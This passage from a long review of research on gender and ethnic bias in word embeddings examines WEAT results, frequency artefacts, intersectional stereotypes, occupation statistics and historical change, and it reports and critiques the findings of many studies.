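| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers / insects | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Career / family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics / arts | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
| Science / arts | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |

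The career–family result looks very consistent across languages, but Lauscher and Glavaš left the names in English. In Turkish, the test thus measures how Turkish Wikipedia writes about people called John and Lisa, many of whom are presumably foreigners. The mathematics and science tests used translated words throughout, which makes them better evidence about each language, but their results were much less consistent. Both tests showed the expected stereotype only in English and Spanish. In Turkish, one test strongly showed the stereotype and the other strongly showed the reverse, perhaps partly because Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", which leaves fewer words that distinguish the genders.

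XWEAT, the translated collection of tests, leaves out the three racial tests because most of the American names were too rare in the other languages. It therefore doesn't measure ethnic stereotypes outside English. Other countries have different ethnic groups, so they would need their own lists rather than translated ones.

Lauscher and Glavaš also compared embedding methods on one corpus, English Wikipedia. The career–family effect was between 1.75 and 1.83 in GloVe, fastText and word2vec's continuous bag-of-words model. The racial effects were between 1.16 and 1.40 in GloVe, but slightly negative and not significant in the other two. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less sensitive to biased contexts because it uses word fragments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bag-of-words model doesn't use fragments and showed no significant racial effect either.

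The kind of text also mattered. GloVe vectors trained on tweets showed smaller effects than those trained on Wikipedia (1.2 against 1.8 on the career–family test) and no significant association between men and mathematics or science. Lauscher and Glavaš had expected the opposite and had no explanation.

### Do the most common words lean male?

WEAT covers only the associations that a researcher thinks of testing. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, instead measured the lean of every common word, using its average similarity to eight female words and eight male ones. These are the shares that leaned male in two embeddings of web text:

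| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 774 leaned male, which researchers took as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. Most of the leans were slight, however. Only 178 words leaned male with at least a medium effect size, and 37 leaned female to that degree.

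A more serious problem is that frequent words can lean male even when the words around them are random. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which destroys every association between words but keeps each word's frequency. They then trained new vectors on the shuffled text and measured gender with the same sixteen words. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effect sizes, in both GloVe and skip-gram.

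The likely cause is that male words are more common than female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and word vectors partly reflect frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) varied how often "he" occurred while keeping "she" almost constant. As "he" became more common, frequent words in GloVe moved towards the male side and rare words towards the female side, whether people thought of them as masculine, feminine or neutral. The change sometimes reversed the order of two words.

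Valentini and colleagues also measured bias directly from co-occurrence counts and found only a slight male lean, at all word frequencies. Some male default may therefore be real, but its size can't be determined from the 77% figure. The surplus of "he" over "she" is a separate bias, better measured by counting the pronouns.

Word frequency doesn't explain as easily which subjects are associated with each gender. For each gender, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium association and sorted them into eleven clusters. The male clusters included engineering, big technology companies, sport, religion and war. The female clusters included cooking, fashion, beauty and health, and two consisted of pornographic or obscene words. Those two contained "girl", "Mom" and "teens", as well as "Asian", which combines an ethnic stereotype with a sexual one.

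Their other results were weaker. Across nearly 20,000 words that people had rated, those closer to men had somewhat higher ratings for dominance (a correlation of 0.19) and those closer to women had slightly higher ratings for pleasantness (0.09). Of 965 words related to big technology companies, 62% leaned male, but so did about the same share of common words in general.

### Stereotypes found without a list

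Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, used an algorithm to choose both the groups and the words. They started with first names from US Social Security records, removed names with other common meanings, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorted the rest into twelve groups by the similarity of their vectors. They also sorted 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food and occupations. For each group of names, the algorithm picked three words from each category that were closer to that group than to the others.

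To find out which matches could be due to chance, they randomly rotated all the word vectors, kept the names in place, and searched again. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how strong the best matches would be if names and words were unrelated. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found 235 significant associations in the Google News vectors, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe.

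Nobody had told the algorithm about gender or ethnicity, but the groups differed in both. These are some of the occupations it matched to them in the Google News vectors:

| Who has the names in the group | Occupation words |
| --- | --- |
| 98% female, 84% White | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| 4% female, 86% White | pitchman, retired, pundit |
| 5% female, 32% Black, 59% White | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy |
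| 56% female, 70% Hispanic | translator, interpreter, smuggler |
| 65% female, 32% Asian, 56% White | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |

The third group's words for crime were "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault". The group of mostly Hispanic names matched "illegal immigrant" and "deported".

Swinger and colleagues then asked crowd workers which names society would stereotypically link to the words. The workers' most common choice, from about eight options on average, agreed with the algorithm 65% of the time. Agreement was lowest for GloVe, at 48%, even though it had the most significant associations. Only the 37% of workers who passed a test on matching names to groups took part, so they weren't typical Americans.

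Removing names from a document wouldn't remove these associations. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A CV that mentions a college sport could therefore have associations with gender or race even without the applicant's name.

### Race and gender together

Separate tests for race and gender can miss bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) drew ten names of Black women, ten names of White women and ten female words, and calculated the similarity of every pair in GloVe. He then compared the results with two idealized patterns. The real similarities had a correlation of 0.67 with the pattern in which female words are associated only with White women's names, and 0.09 with the pattern in which they are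 associated only with Black women's names.

Black women's names also matched words for Black identity less well than Black men's names did (0.17 against 0.30). This difference is smaller, and the word list is rough, with only "Black", "Africa" and ten country names. Lepori interprets the results to mean that GloVe represents the typical woman as White and the typical Black person as male. Rare names could also contribute, because their vectors are less informative.

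*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) generally found larger effects in contextual models when it compared African American women with the most privileged group than when it varied only race or only gender.

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, avoided names and used lists of group words, such as "African" and "woman". They placed 100 personality traits on two axes, from White to Black and from men to women, and counted how many fell into each quarter:

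| Quarter | GloVe, web text | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

White men came first in all three, but the figure for Black women ranged from 5% to 23%. In BERT, White women had the most traits. The counts also depend on the assumption that zero is the neutral point of each axis, which the shuffled Wikipedia experiment gives good reason to doubt.

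Charlesworth and colleagues reduced that problem by recentring the axes before calculating the share of positive traits for each group. The differences by race and gender were then modest. Of the traits in the White men's quadrant, 56% were positive, compared with 50% for White women, 48% for Black women and 43% for Black men. Social class made a much larger difference. Positive traits made up 78% of those for rich White people and 69% for rich Black people, but only 26% for poor White people and 21% for poor Black people.

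### What names can and cannot show about ethnicity

Names carry information about ethnicity. *What's in a Name?* (2019) clustered the vectors of people's full names from a set of online biographies and found some clusters of mostly White names, others of mostly non-White names, and one of mostly Asian names. Names are also the right thing to study for some questions, such as those about hiring, because an employer or a program that ranks CVs often has little else to indicate an applicant's ethnicity.

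Names are an imperfect substitute for ethnic groups. None of the twelve groups of names that Swinger and colleagues found in the Google News vectors was majority Black. Even the group whose words included "aggravated assault" was 59% White by their statistics, so its associations apply to a certain kind of name rather than to Black Americans as a whole. First names produced no Asian American group, probably because many Asian American parents choose names that are common among other Americans. A largely Asian group appeared when the researchers used surnames instead.

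How Black a name seems to people is also related to other characteristics, such as education, according to work by Michael Gaddis that Lepori cites. This matters for the WEAT results on race because class strongly affected the traits that Charlesworth and colleagues measured. If the African American names in the WEAT lists suggest poverty more often than the European American names, some of the difference in pleasantness could be a stereotype about poor people. Researchers could check this by matching the names by class.

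A name also doesn't reveal how its bearer identifies. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) criticizes researchers for relying on a narrow range of data that leaves out self-identified race, and argues that names and hand-picked identity terms aren't enough to uncover a model's bias. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) also objects on ethical grounds to inferring race or gender from names, because the inference can misgender people or assign them to the wrong race. That risk is greatest when a system labels individuals. WEAT only compares averages over lists of names, so the main danger there is that researchers will draw a conclusion about an ethnic group from names that many of its members don't have.

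## Do the associations follow social facts or people's beliefs?

The associations follow both social facts and beliefs, but the best available comparison suggests that people's stereotypes about a job predict its gender association better than the share of women in it does. Words for jobs that employ mostly women tend to lie nearer to female words, and the associations shifted over the twentieth century as women entered more occupations.

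### Occupation words and labour statistics

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues looked up the percentage of women in 50 one-word occupations, such as "plumber", "lawyer" and "hygienist", in US labour statistics for 2015. The official categories are often phrases like "chemical engineer", which had no vector, so they used a broader word ("engineer") or dropped the job. They scored each word by how much nearer it was to eight female words than to eight male ones. In GloVe vectors from web text, the correlation between this score and the percentage of women was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

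They repeated the exercise with 50 first names that both women and men have, such as "Jamie" and "Leslie", using data from the 1990 census. The correlation was 0.84. Few people have strong stereotypes about who is called Jamie, so this is decent evidence that vectors can reflect facts about the people in a text.

Garg and colleagues found a looser fit. They measured each occupation's lean with the relative norm difference, which compares its distances to the average female and male vectors, and set it against the percentage of women in the job minus the percentage of men. The table shows r², the share of the variation in the words' lean that job shares account for. (A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an r² of 0.81.)

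| Embedding | Occupations | r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec, Google News | 66 | 0.50 |
| word2vec, Google News, professional jobs only | 29 | 0.60 |
| GloVe, web text | 66 | 0.15 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 66 | 0.11 |

These figures come from the journal version, which Garg and colleagues published in April 2018. The 2017 preprint used a logarithmic measure of job shares, and its figure for the first row was 0.46. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the Google News correlation as 0.50, but that is the square of the correlation, which is about 0.71.

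With GloVe vectors from web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, while Garg and colleagues found about 0.39. The studies used different formulas and perhaps different releases of the vectors, but the choice of jobs may matter more. Only 22 of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' 50 occupations are on Garg and colleagues' list. That list has more words with other uses, such as "porter", "mason" and "cook", which are also surnames. The 0.90 is therefore probably near the top of the range, and quoting it as the general strength of the relationship would be a mistake.

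### Job shares against stereotypes

People's stereotypes follow job shares, so a correlation between the vectors and job shares doesn't show which of the two the vectors follow. To separate stereotypes from job shares, Garg and colleagues tried using stereotype ratings of occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. Garg and colleagues had a rating, a job share and a vector for each of 44 occupations.

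| What predicts the word's lean | r² |
| --- | --- |
| Women's share of the job | 0.45 |
| Crowd workers' stereotype ratings | 0.66 |
| Both together | 0.67 |

In a regression with both predictors, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed, the stereotype ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 0.00001), but the job shares had no detectable effect (p = 0.20). So when two jobs employ the same share of women, the word for the one people consider more feminine tends to lie nearer to the female words.

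Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in a related check. They used the share of women in each job to predict how strongly its word vector leaned female and, separately, how female the crowd rated the job. The errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When a word leaned more female than the job's workforce would suggest, people usually rated the job as more female than that too.

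This is the study's best evidence that embeddings reflect beliefs as well as facts, but it doesn't show that facts are irrelevant. Job shares alone account for 54% of the variation in the ratings, so with only 44 occupations it is hard to separate the contributions of the two predictors. The comparison also slightly favored the ratings. The crowd workers rated the same words that the vectors represent, while the census counts workers in categories that the researchers had to match to words by hand. The job shares were for 2015, and the news articles were older. A poorly measured predictor tends to look weaker than a well-measured one even if both matter equally.

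### Gender in a century of books

For the historical part of the study, Garg and colleagues used vectors that William Hamilton and colleagues had trained separately for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The vectors were trained on texts from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. The job shares came from US census records that historians had recoded into the occupational categories of 1950, so that a "clerk" in 1910 and one in 1990 belong to the same category.

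In every decade, the words for occupations with a larger share of women were significantly closer to female words, although that share accounted for only 12% to 29% of the variation. Occupation words were on average closer to male words throughout, but they moved steadily towards the middle from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of these jobs rose.

Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score stands for roughly the same share of women in any decade, but their own regressions support this less well than they suggest. On the regression line for each decade, a job with equal numbers of women and men would score about −0.049 in the 1950s and −0.028 in the 1990s, where negative means male. That difference corresponds to about 41 percentage points in women's share of a job on the 1950s line. Occupation words therefore moved towards the female side by more than changes in employment can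 explain.

Attitudes may account for the rest, but so may word frequency. Experiments on Wikipedia have shown that how often "he" and "she" appear affects whether other words are associated more with men or with women. If books mentioned women more often in later decades, the scores could have shifted even if writers described each occupation as before.

Adjectives show more directly how writers described women. To find out when the descriptions changed, Garg and colleagues scored several hundred adjectives in each decade and correlated the scores for every pair of decades. The decades up to the 1960s resembled one another, as did those from the 1970s on. The largest change between neighbouring decades was from the 1960s to the 1970s, and the researchers link it to the women's movement, then at its height.

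However, the date of the break depends on the method and on which words are studied. In vectors made from the same books by another technique, singular value decomposition, the largest break for adjectives fell between the 1970s and the 1980s. For occupations in the original vectors, it fell between the 1980s and the 1990s. The associations do seem to have changed a lot in the last third of the century. The link to the women's movement is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it because the date of the break shifts by a decade or two.

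Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved slowly towards women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them neutral shortly after 2020. Words for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant change, but the difference between the two estimated trends could be due to chance. "Hysterical" was among the five most female adjectives in the 1920s and had left the top hundred by the 1990s, while "emotional" became more female. But results for single words are noisy, and in the Google News vectors "hysterical" is more female than "emotional".

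The adjective associations can be checked against surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which John Williams and Deborah Best asked people which adjectives they associated with women and with men. The vectors for the 1970s and 1990s agreed with these ratings more than chance would predict, but the ratings explained at most about 10% of the variation in the vectors' associations. Embeddings of old books are therefore a rough guide to people's beliefs about women's and men's characters, much rougher than the modern result for occupations might suggest.

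### Surnames and ethnic stereotypes

To represent each ethnic group, Garg and colleagues began with its most distinctive surnames and its most common ones, then kept the 20 that appeared most often in the historical texts. This worked for Asian and Hispanic Americans, with names like "Chen" and "Garcia".

The surname method failed for Black Americans because their list nearly matched the White one and consisted of names that mostly belong to White people. The study therefore can't show how stereotypes about Black Americans changed during segregation or the civil rights movement. The White list also includes "Jackson", "Williams" and "Robinson", which many Black Americans share, so its average vector describes a mixed group. *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, which covers 72 groups between 1900 and 2015, uses group labels instead. This avoids the problem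 of shared surnames, but the meaning of a label can change over a century.

In the Google News vectors, the occupations nearest to Hispanic surnames included "housekeeper", "mason" and "janitor", and those nearest to Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "chemist". Each group's share of the workers in an occupation, taken from the 2010 census, accounted for 28% of the variation in how strongly occupations were associated with Hispanic surnames, but only 6.5% for Asian surnames. The Asian list also had "official" and "secretary" near the top, which suggests that many of the articles were about politicians in Asia, whom the US census doesn't count.

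The adjectives for Asian surnames changed dramatically over the century. These were the five nearest, compared with White surnames:

| Decade | Adjectives |
| --- | --- |
| 1910s | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950s | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990s | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

Garg and colleagues see a shift in the words associated with Asian Americans, from those describing threatening outsiders to those fitting the modern stereotype of passive and sensitive people. The decline of the outsider stereotype is better supported. A list of twenty words for outsiders, including "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", moved steadily away from Asian surnames over the century, except around the Second World War. The evidence for the modern stereotype comes mostly from picking words out of a mixed list, since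 the top ten for the 1990s also include "active" and "forceful".

"Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes" found two significant shifts in the adjectives associated with Asians, one between the 1950s and 1960s and another between the 1970s and 1980s. It links the first to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the second to continued immigration and the growing number of US-born Asian Americans. But the act passed mid-decade, so it could have influenced only some of the books from the 1960s. American books also mention people in Asia, so wars and foreign politics may have contributed to the shifts.

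The associations of Russian surnames changed most sharply around the start and the end of the Cold War, which fits the idea that the vectors respond to events. Hispanic surnames were meant as a control, because no single event dominated the history of Hispanic immigration. Garg and colleagues describe the changes for these surnames as steady, but the same statistical test found a significant break between the 1920s and the 1930s. If a break can appear in the control without an obvious cause, matching the other breaks to events after the fact is risky.

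Surveys of Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 provide some independent evidence about attitudes in these years. Psychologists asked the students which traits they associated with various nationalities. Traits that students often attributed to Chinese people tended to lie nearer to Chinese surnames in embeddings trained on books from the same decade (r² = 0.15). For the traits with scores in both 1933 and 1969, the change in students' answers predicted the change in the vectors quite well (r² = 0.47). That result is encouraging but based on only twelve adjectives and students at one elite university.

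### Islam and terrorism in the *New York Times*

Garg and colleagues also trained GloVe vectors on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows. Words such as "terror", "bomb" and "violence" lay nearer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity throughout the period, and the gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

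The timing is much more convincing here than for immigration, because the windows are short and the events have exact dates. But if the association follows events, it is harder to interpret as a stereotype. A newspaper that reports an attack by Islamist militants will put "Muslim" and "bomb" in the same article even if the reporter has no prejudice against Muslims. The word lists also make the comparison uneven. The list for Islam includes "ayatollah", "emir" and "Shiite", which are common in news about conflict in the Middle East, while the list for Christianity includes "baptism", "salvation" and "gospel".

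The association could still encourage a stereotype, since the stories about Muslims that people read and software is trained on would be mainly about violence. Editors can create a misleading picture through their choice of which Muslims to write about, even if every article is accurate.

### Other periods and other countries

Other researchers have since extended the historical work. Jones et al., in *Stereotypical Gender Associations*, used embeddings of English books from every decade between 1800 and 2000 and found that the links between gender and career, family, science and the arts weakened over time. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, in *The Geometry of Culture*, used similar methods to study social class in a century of books, and checked the associations against surveys. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* trained embeddings on three-year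 periods of a Kenyan newspaper, the *Daily Nation*, from 1998 to 2019, and checked them against embeddings trained on single years.

Comparisons between countries are another way to test whether language follows social facts. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries and 51 US regions, using English tweets from 2018.

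In countries where words about government were closer to female words in tweets, women tended to have more political power, according to an index from the World Economic Forum (r² = 0.28). In US states where words about threats were closer to female words, women tended to earn less relative to men (r² = 0.51). For randomly chosen word lists, r² never exceeded 0.09. The political result could arise simply because tweets mention female politicians more often where there are more of them. The result for threats is harder to explain as a reflection of social facts. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men in some cultures assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but the analysis of tweets doesn't test this.

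The correlations are probably too high. Friedman and colleagues first selected the words from each list that worked best in a fifth of the countries, then measured the fit in all of them, including that fifth. They also tried many combinations of lists and statistics, so some would have matched by chance. The results also depended on the training method. In a separate comparison, threat words accounted for 61% of the variation in the pay gap with word2vec's skip-gram but only 30% with GloVe. People who tweet in English are also an unusual group in many countries.

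*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* compared languages using fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on web text for 75. It used versions of WEAT to test how gender was associated with career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts. The stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the associations simply reflect social facts, because women in richer countries generally have better access to education and professional work. Such comparisons have to account for the amount of text in each language, since vectors trained on less text are noisier. Languages such as Spanish are also spoken in both rich and poor countries, which makes it harder to link a language to a level of national wealth.

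### Mirror, record or exaggeration?

Embeddings are best understood as a record of what people choose to write. Social facts influence those choices, which is why the associations correlate with job shares. But in Garg and colleagues' results, the fit to the same job statistics ranged from 11% to 50% across news, web text and Wikipedia. If the vectors simply reflected American society, all three should fit about equally well. Some of the gap may come from using GloVe for two of the corpora and word2vec for the other, but the texts also differ in which people they mention and why.

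Writers also put words together for reasons unrelated to who does a job. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, notes that in "he went to the doctor", "he" counts as a male word next to "doctor", although the doctor may be a woman. Embeddings have the same problem because they learn from nearby words, not from who did what. Writers may also mention gender more often when it is unexpected, which could help explain why "judge" lay further towards the female side of the Google News vectors than the share of judges who are women would predict.

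Garg and colleagues argue that language is more biased than job statistics can account for. Their regression shows that the vectors contain stereotypes not explained by the share of women in each job, but it doesn't show that the vectors exaggerate those shares. A distance between vectors has no natural conversion into a percentage of workers, so no particular score is the correct one for a job with 80% women. A regression line also always leaves some words above it and some below. "Nurse" was more female than the line predicted and "carpenter" more male, as exaggeration would imply, but "secretary" was more male than predicted.

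A direct test would compare the share of women among the nurses mentioned in the training text with the share among real nurses. If the share in the text were higher, the exaggeration would come from the writers. Any further exaggeration in the vectors would come from the training algorithm.

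## How do stereotypes get from the text into the vectors?

A word's vector depends on all the words that occur around it in the corpus, so a stereotype can enter an embedding even if no sentence states it. "Nurse" ends up near "she" largely because the two words appear near similar words. Training also adds distortions, which affect some words much more than others.

### From sentences to counts to vectors

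A text might contain the sentences "The nurse comforted the children" and "She comforted the children". If the program counts the four words on either side of each word, the first sentence adds one to the counts for "nurse" near "comforted" and "nurse" near "children", and the second does the same for "she". The rows for "nurse" and "she" in the count table become more alike, even though neither sentence contains both words.

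After many such sentences, an invented corpus might give these counts:

| | near "male" | near "female" | near "comforted" | near "children" | near "engine" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | 6 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| she | 2 | 2 | 24 | 30 | 5 |
| he | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 30 |

"Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "she" and 0.45 with "he", even though "male" occurs near "nurse" six times as often as "female" does. Cosine similarity compares the whole rows, and the other columns outweigh the "male" and "female" columns.

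Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the reweighted table behind word2vec's skip-gram contains pointwise mutual information (PMI), shifted by a constant:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In the invented table, "nurse" has 43 of the 160 counts and "comforted" has 52, so they would occur together about 14 times by chance. They actually occur together 20 times, which gives a PMI of log(20/14), or 0.36. For "nurse" and "engine", the PMI is −2.3. When PMI replaces the counts, "nurse" is still much closer to "she" (0.59) than to "he" (−0.81), mainly because "nurse" and "she" both rarely occur near "engine".

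Compressing these rows into a few hundred numbers loses some detail, so training favours patterns that many words share.

Two words have a first-order association when they occur together, as in "male nurse", and a second-order association when they occur in similar contexts. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) tested skip-gram on artificial data with both kinds and found that skip-gram picks up second-order information that plain PMI misses.

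The invented table resembles a real case. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". If we counted only those phrases, "nurse" would seem a more male word than "quarterback". Yet in the Google News vectors, "nurse" is closer to the female words.

Direct counts can still measure bias if they cover more than one phrase. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) added up a word's direct associations with a list of group-defining words, and found that this measured the bias of a corpus more accurately than vector similarity did.

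### Reporting bias

Writers specify "male nurse" because they expect readers to assume a nurse is a woman. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", and "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

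Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about whatever interests them, so expected facts still appear in text. "Brown hair" is still more common in the web text than "red hair", though the difference is much smaller than in the population.

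Facts that people leave unstated can still appear in text as assumptions. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" takes it for granted that people have two legs. Similarly, a writer who would never bother to write "female nurse" may well write "the nurse took off her coat". Pronouns like this are probably one of the main ways unstated expectations about gender reach the vectors.

Colours offer a simpler test of reporting bias, because there is a right answer. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reported that small language models exaggerated this bias, but very large ones such as GPT-3 and PaLM overcame some forms of it. Overcoming the bias improves a model's knowledge of colours,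 but a model that recovers what writers leave unsaid may also recover their assumption that nurses are women.

### Tracing a WEAT score back to documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to a WEAT score. Deleting each document in turn, training a new embedding and comparing the scores would have been infeasible for more than a million newspaper articles, so they used influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a trained model would change if some of its data were different.

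For each document, they subtracted its co-occurrence counts from the full table, estimated new GloVe vectors for any WEAT words it contained, and recalculated the score. The estimate for a word with vector w is

new w ≈ w − (1/V) H⁻¹ (g′ − g)

Here V is the vocabulary size. The gradients g and g′ show which way training would move the word's vector with and without the document, and H describes how strongly the word's remaining counts resist that movement. To keep the calculation manageable, Brunet and colleagues treated the rest of the model, including the context-word vectors, as fixed.

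They applied this to 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One test compared how close science and arts words were to male and female words. Science words were more strongly associated with male words than arts words were, with an effect size of 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the *Times*.

Removing the ten Wikipedia articles that contributed most to the score cut it by 40%, and removing 100 reversed it. In the *Times* corpus, removing 1,000 articles (0.07% of the total) was enough to reverse the score.

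Brunet and colleagues checked their estimates by deleting sets of articles and retraining. They deleted whole sets because WEAT scores vary between training runs, which would hide the effect of a single article. The estimates closely matched the retrained scores (r² of at least 0.985), although they understated the size of the change when the bias reversed. Of the 40 sets chosen by the method, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

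The chosen articles also affected word2vec, although the method for choosing them wasn't designed for it. Removing the 10,000 *Times* articles (less than 1% of the corpus) that contributed most to the GloVe score reduced word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Its accuracy on analogies didn't change significantly.

Most of the influential articles made sense. Those that strengthened the association between men and science included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. One that weakened it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which is further evidence that shared contexts matter. A simpler method that looked for changes in the PMI table did much worse, and the ten Wikipedia articles it picked lowered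 the score by only 4%.

Many of the influential articles, which made up 0.07% of the *Times*, were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their WEAT lists. A rare word's vector depends on few co-occurrence counts, so a handful of articles can change it a lot, and WEAT gives it as much weight as a common word. Deleting the articles would fix the test score but might do little for scientific words outside the test. Their influence on the score therefore doesn't show that the newspaper's stereotypes about science were concentrated in them.

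### Word frequency and underrepresented groups

A word's frequency also affects its vector, regardless of what writers say about a group. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* found that frequent words tend to have high cosine similarity to one another in skip-gram, GloVe and fastText, even after the researchers shuffled the text. They suggest that the vectors of rare words barely move from their random starting points early in training, while those of frequent words get many varied updates. As training continues on shuffled text, frequency becomes the main difference between the vectors.

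In the experiment that varied how often "he" occurred, GloVe placed "war" and "battle" further towards the female side than "hostess" once "he" was rare enough. Changing the frequency of "european" relative to "african" similarly distorted the measurement of ethnic associations.

Embeddings are likely to associate ethnic minority names with unpleasant words simply because the names are rare. Negative words are rarer in English than positive ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near each other. A rare name can therefore end up near negative words even if everyone who uses it does so in a friendly way.

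van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found evidence of this in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each one. They ran WEAT on every copy, using African American and European American names, and compared the scores with other measures of racial attitudes in the same areas.

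| Measure of the area | Correlation with WEAT | Coefficient after controlling for the frequency of Black names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five correlations in the middle column were significant, although three ran in the unexpected direction. None of the coefficients in the last column was significant. Controlling for the share of Black names among all the names from the test shrank the first four relationships by 57% to 74%, and the one with segregation by 37%. All five relationships had stayed significant under ordinary controls for poverty, education and population, so a researcher who used only those controls could easily have missed the problem.

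The study shows that differences in WEAT scores between places can partly be an artefact of how often people mention a group. African American names were also rarer in large web corpora, so some of their association with unpleasant words there may be an artefact too, though the study doesn't show that all of it is. Even if a name is associated with unpleasant words only because it is rare, software that uses the vectors and treats the name as unpleasant still disadvantages the people who have it.

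Word frequency also causes a problem in WEAT's formula, because a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, so WEAT finds a bias that isn't in the co-occurrence statistics. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that, under idealized conditions, a neutral word has equal cosines with two attribute words only if those two words are equally frequent.

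They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof supports a narrower conclusion, because although any error is an overestimate when a word is truly neutral, the same error could make a real lean look smaller. They also think the problem usually goes unnoticed for gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But "he" appears more than three times as often as "she" in Wikipedia, so this is less reassuring for that pair.

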